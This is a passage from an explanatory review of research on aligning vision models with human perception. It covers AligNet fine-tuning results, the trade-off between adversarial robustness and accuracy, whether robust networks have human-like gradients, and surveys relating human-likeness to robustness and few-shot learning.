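| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| Noise ceiling | 61.92 | 65.92 | 89.21 |

The main text reports that fine-tuning improved ViT-L's score on class-boundary triplets by a relative 0.62%, but the scores it gives fall from 93.67% to 93.24%. The second figure is very probably a misprint, since the supplement gives it as 94.24%, which matches the stated improvement almost exactly.

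Every model improved on coarse-grained triplets, by between 11 and 33 points, and ended above the noise ceiling. A model can exceed the ceiling because a majority vote is less affected by chance than one person's choice. Suppose five people judge each triplet, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the most popular image and a 20% chance of choosing each of the others. If ties are broken at random, one person will match the majority of the other four about 49% of the time. A model that always chooses the popular image will match the majority of all five about 77% of the time. AligNet's 68.6% may therefore be well below the best attainable score.

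The fine-grained gains are smaller, and no model reached the ceiling. Most models still improved, which is somewhat surprising because the THINGS data contain no triplets of the same kind of object. DINOv1 started near the ceiling and did not change.

AligNet matters most for networks that a linear transform could not align well. Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted the kind of transform used for the teacher to each student, without changing the student's weights. On coarse-grained triplets, this brought SigLIP to 68.2%, almost the same as full fine-tuning, but ViT-L only to 41.8%. On THINGS, fine-tuning mainly lifted the weaker networks to the level at which linear transforms had stalled, and the best AligNet student reached 62.5%, barely above that level.

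Fine-tuning also reversed the effect of model size. Among the three supervised ViTs, the largest was the least aligned on coarse-grained triplets before fine-tuning and the most aligned afterwards. The larger networks were better able to learn the human similarity structure, although a comparison of the original networks alone would have suggested that greater size makes a model less human-like.

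The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. Before fine-tuning, a network's uncertainty about a coarse-grained triplet was almost uncorrelated with how long people took to answer. Afterwards, the correlation was between 0.4 and 0.5, though the main text and the supplement differ on the exact values.

Models can also get close to human agreement without fine-tuning on similarity judgements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025 that answers questions about images, scored 61.3% on coarse-grained, 61.3% on fine-grained and 89.9% on class-boundary triplets. On coarse-grained triplets, it scored higher than all of the original vision models but lower than all of the AligNet students.

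### Learning from few examples and robustness

In one-shot classification, a linear probe learns each category from a single labelled image. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four models on ten datasets, and AligNet raised accuracy in 32 of the 40 comparisons. The other eight appear only as points in a plot and are not named in the paper's text.

One of AligNet's larger gains was on pet breeds, where DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold, from at most 37%. DINOv2's original features had separated breeds well in Sundaram and colleagues' tests, so AligNet seems to have made that information easier to use from a single example. Tuning on NIGHTS, by contrast, had lowered accuracy on the same task. With ten examples per category, the average gain from AligNet was 2.4 points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L.

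The main test for distribution shift was BREEDS, the group of four datasets that includes Entity-13 and Entity-30. AligNet improved every model on all four, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the AligNet triplets come from the whole ImageNet training set, including the subcategories that BREEDS withholds from the classifier. The fine-tuned network had therefore already learned to place the withheld dog breeds, for example, near other dogs.

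Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a ViT-B from random weights using only AligNet triplets. The model matched the pretrained students on Entity-13 and Entity-30, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. This also suggests that success on BREEDS depends mostly on the broad groupings that AligNet teaches directly.

ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, is a better test of unfamiliar images. Accuracy on it rose for all the models in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 points. Across a wider set of models in the supplement, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, 1.8 on images with corruptions such as noise and blur, and 1.4 on renditions such as drawings and sculptures. But the SigLIP models became slightly less accurate on corruptions and renditions. SigLIP2,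 a stronger successor, gained little or nothing across the ImageNet variants and lost accuracy on some.

The strongest models thus gained the least, so the average improvement is weak evidence of whether AligNet moves the Pareto frontier. The BREEDS results are more encouraging, because the large SigLIP teacher network had the best original scores there and still improved when Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own triplets.

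None of these tests measured adversarial robustness, since none used perturbations computed to cause errors. The supplement compares AligNet with adversarial training, but only by accuracy on ordinary photographs, ImageNet variants and corrupted images. That comparison is also unreliable, because it takes the scores for the other methods from an earlier survey. On corrupted images, an ordinary ViT-B scored 34.3% in the survey, while the AligNet ViT-B scored 72.3%. Fine-tuning added only 1.8 points on average, so nearly all of this difference must come from how the two teams trained or tested their models.

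Training a network to group images by meaning could also make it ignore how they look. On BAPPS, the dataset of distorted patches, no score changed by more than 1.8 points. Most models improved slightly, while DINOv1 became significantly worse at judging distortions and better at judging the outputs of image-processing algorithms. These results come from the first five layers of each network, and AligNet changes the later layers more. The results are good evidence that the early layers still register distortions, but the final representation could have lost some of that sensitivity.

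### How much comes from the human choices?

The teacher was larger than the students and had been trained on far more data than most of them, so imitating it might have improved them even without any human judgements. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP teacher, which had not been adjusted to the human choices. The table gives average agreement with people, in percent, calculated from their results for the seven students.

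| Test | Original students | Unaligned teacher | Aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5 | 48.2 | 61.1 |
| Levels, coarse-grained | 44.5 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| Levels, fine-grained | 51.6 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| Levels, class-boundary | 86.7 | 91.4 | 93.8 |

The unaligned teacher produced about a third of the total gain on THINGS, 45% of the gain on coarse-grained triplets, and about two thirds of the gain on fine-grained and class-boundary triplets. The human choices therefore contributed most to the arrangement of broad categories, which the THINGS judgements mainly concern. These figures are averages, and DINOv2 was an important exception. The unaligned teacher made it less aligned at all three levels, lowering its coarse-grained score from 57.4% to 49.4%, so DINOv2's improvement depended entirely on the human data.

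Students of the aligned teacher had higher one-shot accuracy than students of the unaligned teacher in 80 of 110 comparisons, a statistically significant advantage. But this difference was much smaller than the gain over the original models, and Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute most of the few-shot improvement to the teacher and the distillation method. Random triplets gave substantially worse results than triplets based on the teacher's clusters, while triplets based on ordinary ImageNet labels worked as well as the cluster-based ones.

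This control is the paper's best evidence about a trade-off. It holds the teacher's architecture, the distillation method and the source of the images constant, and adds only the human information. This raises alignment on coarse-grained triplets by about 13 points and also slightly raises one-shot accuracy, so more alignment of this kind need not make a model worse at learning new categories. However, someone interested only in one-shot accuracy could get most of the benefit without any human judgements.

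The role of the human data in robustness is less certain because the paper does not report the same comparison for BREEDS or ImageNet-A. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that some students outperformed the teacher on Entity-30, which they consider suggestive evidence that the human information mattered more than the teacher did. But the students also had extra training on ImageNet triplets, which could have helped them on a test made from ImageNet categories.

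Forty-nine people also judged pairs of images on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. They rated how similar in meaning the two images were, and both always came from the same ImageNet category. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the aligned version and at −0.12 with those from the unaligned one, which seemed to separate images by colour or style. The instructions told people to ignore superficial visual features, so the result shows that the human data shifted ViT-B towards meaning, but not that people would prefer the aligned version's judgements when appearance matters.

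### Context and shared structure

AligNet still gives each image one fixed representation, although people's judgements change with context. Born and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a dataset in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned each answer into odd-one-out triplets, each made of the two chosen images and one unchosen image, with the central image as context. The table shows the percentage of triplets on which each model matched the human answer, with and without their method, which lets the context change the weight of each feature.

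| Model | Original | AligNet | Original with context | AligNet with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 57.1 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 57.9 | 53.9 | 67.2 |

AligNet improved all three models on judgements that were not used to train it. This is useful confirmation, though the two research teams overlap. After Born and colleagues trained their method on about a million triplets, AligNet's advantage over it almost disappeared for SigLIP but was still 13 points for the supervised ViT. SigLIP's original features apparently already contained the information needed to predict people's choices, whereas the ViT benefited from changes to the whole network.

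The method also raised the AligNet models' scores by 9 to 11 points. Part of the gain came from fitting them to the new dataset, but most came from the context. So some of AligNet's remaining disagreement with people comes from context rather than noise, and better fixed distances would not remove it. One weakness is that the triplets treat the two chosen images as similar to each other, though a person might have picked one for its colour and the other for the kind of object it showed.

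Fine-tuning on AligNet also made the students' representations much more like one another. Any common teacher would have this effect, so it is not in itself a sign of human-likeness. But even among models without a common teacher, those that share more structure tend to agree better with people. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) reduced each of 162 models' similarities among 22,248 object images to 50 dimensions, and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted human similarity judgements better. Neither model size nor task performance explained which models had these dimensions, so on this measure greater accuracy does not seem to move a model towards the shared structure or away from it.

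## Adversarial training, accuracy and human-like gradients

AligNet's robustness tests used difficult photographs and ordinary image damage, not perturbations computed to cause errors. The usual defence against such perturbations is adversarial training, which adds them to the training images. This makes a classifier much more robust to them but usually less accurate on ordinary images. It also seems to make the classifier's gradient look more like the object in the picture. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel. In this section, alignment means agreement between the pixels a network is sensitive to and the features people see or use.

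### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within a fixed bound:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, f_θ the network with weights θ, δ the perturbation and ε the bound on its size. The most common bound, ℓ∞, prevents any pixel from changing by more than ε. The usual ε is 8/255 (about 3% of the range from black to white) for the small CIFAR-10 photographs and 4/255 for ImageNet. The main alternative, ℓ2, limits the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, so a large change to a few pixels can count the same as a small change to many.

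Finding the exact worst perturbation is impractical, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the bound. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took ten steps of 2/255 before each update of the network's weights, so each update required nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

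A hypothetical linear classifier shows how adversarial training affects a model. Suppose the score for the correct category is a weighted sum of pixel values, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. The worst perturbation moves every pixel against its weight, which lowers the score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. If one classifier gives 100 pixels a weight of 0.5 each, the attacker can lower its score by 5. If another uses only the ten most informative pixels, with a weight of 1 each, the attacker can lower its score by only 1. A lead of 3 over the other category therefore survives in the second classifier but not in the first. However, the second classifier ignores 90 pixels that carry a little information, so it may be less accurate when there is no attacker.

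Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, observed this in a linear classifier that separated handwritten fives from sevens. The classifier gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label after ordinary training, but after adversarial training it gave none to pixels whose relation to the label was below a certain strength.

### The accuracy cost in 2018

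Tsipras and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 against attacks with three different bounds. The table shows ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly after an attack within the bound used in training. "Mixed" training used half ordinary and half adversarial images. A network trained only on ordinary images had 92.2% ordinary accuracy and at most 1% robust accuracy at every bound.

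| Bound | Adversarial: ordinary (%) | Adversarial: robust (%) | Mixed: ordinary (%) | Mixed: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6 | 69.9 | 90.1 | 69.1 |
| 4/255 | 86.5 | 57.8 | 88.3 | 55.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 84.7 | 37.6 |

At the largest bound, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from zero to 42% and lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 13 points. Mixed training recovered about five of those points but lowered robust accuracy by more than four. Because the architecture and data stayed the same, these results are good evidence that the training method caused the drop in ordinary accuracy.

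Adversarial training does not always reduce ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial training with a small ℓ2 bound left ordinary accuracy about the same, at 99.4% compared with 99.3% for standard training. When Tsipras and colleagues used only a small part of the MNIST training set, adversarial training clearly improved accuracy, apparently because the perturbed images worked as extra training data. The benefit shrank as they added images, and eventually adversarial training lowered accuracy. They also constructed a classification problem in which high ordinary accuracy provably rules out high robust accuracy, however much data is available.

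### How far the gap has narrowed

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, has 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy at a bound of 8/255. Its ordinary accuracy is higher than that of the undefended network of 2018. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks, so the gain in robustness is probably larger than the figures show. But undefended networks have improved too, and the best now reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

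*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with undefended ones. The next table shows the most robust model on each dataset and two estimates of the loss in accuracy that comes with robustness. The first is the average accuracy gap between robust models and undefended models of exactly the same architecture. The second is the average accuracy gap between the ten most robust models and the best undefended model of any kind.

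| Dataset and bound | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gap, same architecture (points) | Gap, top ten to best undefended (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Neither estimate isolates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. The best undefended ImageNet model, CoCa, learned from a huge collection of labelled and captioned images, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra data, so the larger gap partly reflects a difference in data. The same-architecture comparison probably understates the loss, because many of its ImageNet baselines come from the original training recipes, and newer recipes make the same architectures more accurate. Even so, the average gap of 8.5 points is close to the eight points that Hesse and colleagues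 found in their 11 matched pairs.

The gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and undefended models has narrowed. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6%, 25 points below the best undefended model of that year. For models published in 2024, the latest year on the leaderboard, the average was 77.4% and the gap was just under 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 12 points to 8 over the same period. These averages mix architectures, and later robust models often use better ones, so some of the progress would have occurred without improvements in adversarial training.

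Better training and architectures can raise both ordinary and robust accuracy. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a software toolkit, reports a ResNet50 recipe that beat two less compute-intensive forms of adversarial training on ImageNet, by 5.1 and 9.5 points in ordinary accuracy and by 6.3 and 8.7 points in robust accuracy. Replacing the ResNet50 with a vision transformer of similar size added another 1.3 points of ordinary accuracy and 4.3 points of robust accuracy. The two less intensive methods were evidently well short of the Pareto frontier, so robustness does not fully explain their poor ordinary accuracy.

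Some newer methods try to reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) trained networks to change their internal response smoothly as a perturbation grows, and report a better balance between the two than 12 recent methods on small-image datasets. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that for training images near the boundary between two categories, the strength of the perturbation hardly affects the network's robustness. If so, strongly perturbing those images may reduce ordinary accuracy while adding little robustness.

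Still, recent work has not removed the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports making an adversarially trained ResNet-18 five points more robust on CIFAR-10, but this modestly reduced its ordinary accuracy further. The trade-off also appears when researchers adapt pretrained models to new tasks. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found it consistently across seven fine-tuning methods and six datasets.

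### What more data and computing power can do

Bartoldson and colleagues examined how far scale alone could raise robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, then fitted the loss with the formula

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, so better images help in a way that a larger number of poor ones cannot.

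Their best network learned from 300 million generated images and reached 74% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. That would keep 25,000 modern processors running for about 3,000 years. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but it suggests that gaining robustness through scale takes a very large amount of computing.

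The 90% limit may partly reflect a fault in the test. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label (a horse may no longer look like a horse, for instance), but the benchmark still counts that label as correct. About 10 of the network's 26 points of error could therefore come from images that people also get "wrong", leaving about 16 points where people are more robust.

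### Do robust networks have human-like gradients?

Tsipras and colleagues noticed a possible benefit of adversarial training when they plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other visible features of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping extreme values. A plausible reason is that people ignore the small perturbations used in adversarial training, so a network trained to ignore them too can no longer use patterns that are invisible to people.

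They also let PGD change images by up to about 15 times the training bound on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on a simplified version of ImageNet. The results looked like noisy copies of the original with ordinary networks, but often like a different category with robust ones. They judged all of this by eye and described the work on gradients as exploratory. Two years later, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, still treated the human-likeness of robust networks as a hypothesis, although much research already relied on it.

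Later measurements partly support the observation, because an adversarially trained ResNet agreed best with the ClickMe maps in the 2025 comparison. This test is stricter than looking at a few plots, but it covers only which regions matter, so a smooth blob over a dog's face can score well without following any of the face's features.

If a robust network responds to the same features as people, a perturbation that fools it should sometimes fool people too, as with the horse that stopped looking like a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that attacks fool people more easily when they are designed against a robust network. Attacks on ordinary networks have fooled people only when the viewers had very little time to look.

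However, robust networks do not necessarily categorise images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports this conclusion from a study of four adversarially trained ImageNet models and 17 other robust classifiers. A network could be as insensitive as people to tiny perturbations and still put the boundary between two categories in a different place than people do.

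### The size of a perturbation and what it changes

Standard robustness scores don't reflect which part of an image an attack changes. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* (Feng, Linsley and colleagues, ICLR 2025 workshop) therefore measured two properties of successful attacks. The first is perturbation tolerance, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. The second is alignment, how well that perturbation matches the features people use to recognise the object. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had higher tolerance but lower alignment. Adversarial training and harmonization, which trains a network's gradients to resemble ClickMe maps, both improved tolerance and alignment, but only harmonization preserved ImageNet accuracy.

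In their 2023 paper *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley and colleagues attacked 283 networks on 1,000 photographs from different ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they used three-step PGD to search for the smallest ℓ2 bound within which the attack succeeded. They then calculated the rank correlation between the perturbation and the photograph's ClickMe map.

More accurate networks tended to have higher tolerance (a correlation of 0.70) but lower alignment (−0.53). The most accurate network, a large transformer called EVA, classified 89.6% of ImageNet images correctly, but its attacks had a correlation of −0.15 with the human maps, so they tended to fall outside the parts people find useful. For MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79.0% accuracy, the correlation was 0.38.

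Some of the decline in alignment may come from the change in architecture. Transformers were significantly more tolerant than convolutional networks, and attacks on them were significantly less aligned. Since many of the most accurate networks are transformers, pooling the two groups could produce a decline even if accuracy had no effect on alignment within either group.

The rise in tolerance is also limited evidence of robustness. Linsley and colleagues report that EVA rivalled adversarially trained ResNets in tolerance while being about 22% more accurate. But they averaged the distance needed to fool a network over images, whereas robust accuracy measures how many images the network still classifies correctly when attacks are kept within a bound. Suppose an attack needs distances of 1, 1, 1 and 17 to fool network A on four images, and 4 on every image to fool network B. A has the higher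 average tolerance, 5 compared with 4, yet within a bound of 3 it classifies only one image correctly and B classifies all four correctly. Three steps of PGD is also a weak attack, and a stronger one might find much smaller perturbations that fool some networks. Linsley and colleagues tried a slower, stronger attack only in a very small experiment, which gave a similar pattern.

Image size is another possible problem, because an ℓ2 distance adds up changes over all pixels. EVA uses 336 × 336 images, in which the same change per pixel produces a distance 1.5 times as large as in a 224 × 224 image. But image size cannot explain the whole trend, because accuracy and tolerance still had a correlation of 0.72 with ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel separately.

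### Do human-like gradients make a network robust?

Harmonization trains the gradient to look human-like without showing the network any attacks, so it can test the opposite direction, whether human-like gradients make a network more robust. A harmonized ResNet50 had an average tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, and was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Human-like gradients seem to provide some of the benefit of adversarial training with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

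For harmonized networks, the tolerance result is more informative than the match between attacks and ClickMe maps. Attacks on these networks matched the maps significantly better than attacks on any other network, but the training had optimised for something close to this, since PGD builds its perturbations from the gradient. For small changes, the distance needed to change an answer is roughly the network's lead for that answer divided by the length of the gradient. The harmonizer's loss does not depend on the gradient's overall size, so it did not directly reward greater tolerance.

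The human maps may still not be the cause, because the harmonizer recipe also blends training images and uses softened labels, either of which could affect tolerance. Linsley and colleagues trained control networks without the human maps for four architectures, but not for the ResNet50. Tolerance under a brief PGD attack is also weaker evidence than robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the measure used for adversarially trained models.

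Robustness and human-like gradients could both depend on how strongly a network responds to small changes in its input. Tsipras and colleagues cite work by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised large gradients while training classifiers for digits and characters. The networks' gradients became more human-like without the use of any human maps. If the two properties do share this cause, human-like gradients may be a sign of robustness in some networks without producing it.

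### Does a sensible gradient explain the network?

A gradient can describe a model accurately without looking sensible. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, so it describes the classifier's response exactly. This is true of both the ordinary classifier of fives and sevens, whose weights are scattered over many barely useful pixels, and the robust one, whose weights fall on a few informative pixels. The ordinary classifier's gradient map looks scattered because the model uses scattered evidence. Adversarial training produced a different model that is easier to depict, rather than a better explanation of the ordinary one.

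In a deep network, a gradient can also look sensible but mislead, because it measures only the effect of tiny changes to the image. Suppose a network recognises a dog if either the head or the tail is visible. When both are visible, slightly altering one leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero on both, even though covering both would make the network fail. If the score also responds slightly to the dog's fur, the gradient map will highlight the body, which looks reasonable to a person but does not show what the decision depends on.

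The images that PGD turned into another category are some evidence that gradients in robust networks remain meaningful over larger changes, because the visible alteration changed the network's answer. But PGD recalculates the gradient at every step, so its success does not show that a single map of the original image predicts the effect of a large change. Neither Tsipras and colleagues nor Linsley and colleagues ran the more direct test of covering the regions that each map marks as important.

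Adversarial training also may not concentrate a network on the object. In the 2023 study, attacks on adversarially trained ResNets changed the background at least as much as the object. A map that shows only the object may therefore not be faithful to such a network.

### Training on brain activity

Brain recordings offer another way to make a network respond to images as people do. According to Shao, Ren and colleagues, vision scientists at the University of Illinois, recent work has shown that training networks to match human neural representations improves their adversarial robustness. One proposed explanation is that people rely on coarse patterns, which carry an object's overall shape, while networks depend too much on fine detail that an attacker can easily disrupt. Matching brain activity might then teach a network to prefer coarse patterns. But Shao and colleagues note that people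 have turned out to rely on a narrow range of detail, not on coarse patterns in general.

How brain data makes networks more robust matters for the trade-off with accuracy. If the data simply made networks ignore fine detail, we would expect a loss in accuracy similar to the six points that blurring caused in Wolff and colleagues' experiment. If the data instead taught networks which detail to use, the loss might be smaller. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers need to measure the same network's ordinary accuracy before and after training with brain data, as well as its gain in robustness.

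Training on brain data may not make networks more robust than adversarial training does. Linsley and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Guo and colleagues, which found that neurons in the primate inferotemporal cortex tolerate adversarial perturbations about as well as adversarially trained networks do. On that evidence, a network that copied these neurons perfectly would be no harder to fool than existing robust networks. It might keep more of its accuracy on unperturbed images, but testing that would require a control network trained on the same recordings shuffled among the images.

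## Surveys of many models: human-likeness, accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training makes networks more robust and seems to make their gradients more human-like. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, used more than a hundred existing models to test whether human-like models are more robust in general, including those never trained on attacks. Three other surveys compare human-likeness with accuracy or with other kinds of robustness: *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), the 326-model survey by Hesse and colleagues, and *More Accurate, Less Human*, which concerns visual grouping. "Alignment" refers to a different measure in each survey.

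| Survey | Models | Measure of human-likeness | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoak and colleagues | 118, later 144 | Match with brain recordings and human answers | Adversarial robustness | Weak relation on average |
| Sucholutsky and Griffiths | 491 | Match with similarity judgements | Few-shot learning, distribution shift | Best at high alignment, worst in the middle |
| Hesse and colleagues | 326 | Shape bias | Accuracy, three kinds of robustness and other qualities | Most qualities rise together |
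| *More Accurate, Less Human* | 45 | Error consistency and agreement on grouping | Accuracy | Weak positive relation |

### Alignment benchmarks and adversarial attacks

Hoak and colleagues took their models and alignment scores from Brain-Score, a public collection of benchmarks that compare networks with biological vision. Its neural benchmarks compare a network's internal responses with recordings from the visual cortex. Its behavioural benchmarks compare the network's answers with people's, for example through error consistency on altered images. Its "engineering" benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on ordinary, corrupted or unusual images rather than alignment, although a few measure shape bias.

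Hoak and colleagues tested the networks with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two refined versions of PGD, one that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and one that uses only the network's outputs. They limited the change to each pixel to 0.25/255, 0.5/255 or 1/255, whereas the usual bound for ImageNet is 4/255. They chose these small limits to get a wide spread of scores, since stronger attacks would have reduced the accuracy of most of the networks to near zero. Their results therefore concern resistance to very weak attacks.

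The table comes from the later version by Hoak and colleagues, which covers 144 models. It shows what percentage of the variation in accuracy under attack each type of average score explains.

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Behavioural | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Engineering | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

Explaining 5.7% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of only 0.24. None of the averages was statistically significantly related to robustness under the strongest of the three attacks.

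Even the 19.4% for engineering scores may have little to do with robustness. Hoak and colleagues did not divide accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy, so accurate networks start with an advantage. If a weak attack removes a quarter of every network's correct answers, a network with 80% ordinary accuracy falls to 60% and one with 60% falls to 45%, so the more accurate network looks more robust. Stronger attacks shrink this advantage, which would explain why the share drops to 2.3%.

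Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. Under the strongest attack, the best predictors included a benchmark that compares a network's responses to textures with those of V2, an early visual area, and three that reward a network for answering by shape when shape and texture conflict. These benchmarks are only relatively strong predictors, though Hoak and colleagues call them strong. The scale on their correlation chart runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 explains 16% of the variation.

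Adversarial training could account for much of the link between shape bias and robustness. In the 11 matched pairs that Hesse and colleagues compared, it increased adversarial robustness and raised average shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72. Hoak and colleagues' sample includes adversarially trained networks, and a small group of models that are both robust and biased towards shape can produce a correlation across a whole sample. When Hoak and colleagues mapped all the models by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster. They conclude that optimising models for the right alignment scores could make them more robust. But if the cluster consists largely of adversarially trained networks, the training produced both properties, and raising shape bias in some other way might not improve robustness.

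The findings also changed between the two versions. The first used 118 models and 106 benchmarks. The later one dropped a benchmark on which none of the selected models had a score, and used rank correlations instead of ordinary ones for the individual benchmarks. The highest explained share fell from 13% to 9.4% for neural scores, from 7.1% to 5.7% for behavioural scores and from 27% to 19.4% for engineering scores. In the first version, the neural benchmarks had the more stable and positive correlations as attacks got stronger, while the engineering benchmarks had both positive and negative ones. In the later version, it was the other way round. In both versions, many behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness under the two stronger attacks.

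Both versions leave out VOne networks, which had helped to suggest the link. These networks begin with a simulation of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and earlier work had found them unusually robust. AutoAttack could not run properly on the seven in the collection because they alter or mask the gradients that most attacks follow. Hoak and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests overestimated the networks' robustness for the same reason.

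### Why very low alignment might help

Sucholutsky and Griffiths began with a theoretical argument about learning from few examples. A teacher sees a new object and tells a student where it belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to the dog than to the truck?" The student already knows the dog and the truck, but its own representation would give a different answer to a share ε of such questions. To the student, each answer therefore has a probability ε of being flipped. Information theory gives the usable information in each answer as

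C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C.

If teacher and student never disagree, C is 1. If they disagree on 10% of questions, C is 0.53 and the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers. At 30%, the student needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, C is zero because the answers carry no information. At 90%, C is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that 90% of the answers are flipped can reverse them all. Labels carry the same kind of information as these answers, so Sucholutsky and Griffiths predict that models with either very high or very low alignment need the fewest labelled examples.

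They tested this on 491 ImageNet classifiers, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people on six sets of images. They measured alignment as either the correlation between the model's similarities and people's, or the share of triplet questions on which the model and people agreed. They compared the five most aligned models, the five least aligned and the five closest to the average. The table shows accuracy in percent on three tests of distribution shift for groups chosen by correlation.

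| Test | Highest alignment | Average alignment | Lowest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

The three groups ranked in the same order on few-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. Choosing the groups by agreement on triplets, the measure used in the theory, made the differences smaller. Groups chosen this way scored 44.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% on ImageNet-A.

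These results support the theory only weakly, because the low point is in the wrong place. The theory puts it at 50% agreement, the rate expected from guessing, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured each model's distance from the average alignment in the sample. To benefit from low alignment, a model would have to disagree with people on most triplets, for example by placing a dog closer to a truck than to another dog, and few trained classifiers are likely to do this. If every model agrees with people on more than half of the triplets, the theory predicts a steady rise rather than a U.

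The statistical test does not establish the left side of the U either, because it correlates performance with the squared distance from average alignment. Suppose five models have alignment scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 relative to the average, and their few-shot scores are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Low alignment brings no benefit here, yet the correlation with squared distance is 0.45. The group comparison is better evidence for the left side, but it involves only five models. Most of them could be versions of BEiT, a transformer that first learns by predicting hidden parts of images, since the sample has four BEiT models, all with very low alignment and high few-shot accuracy.

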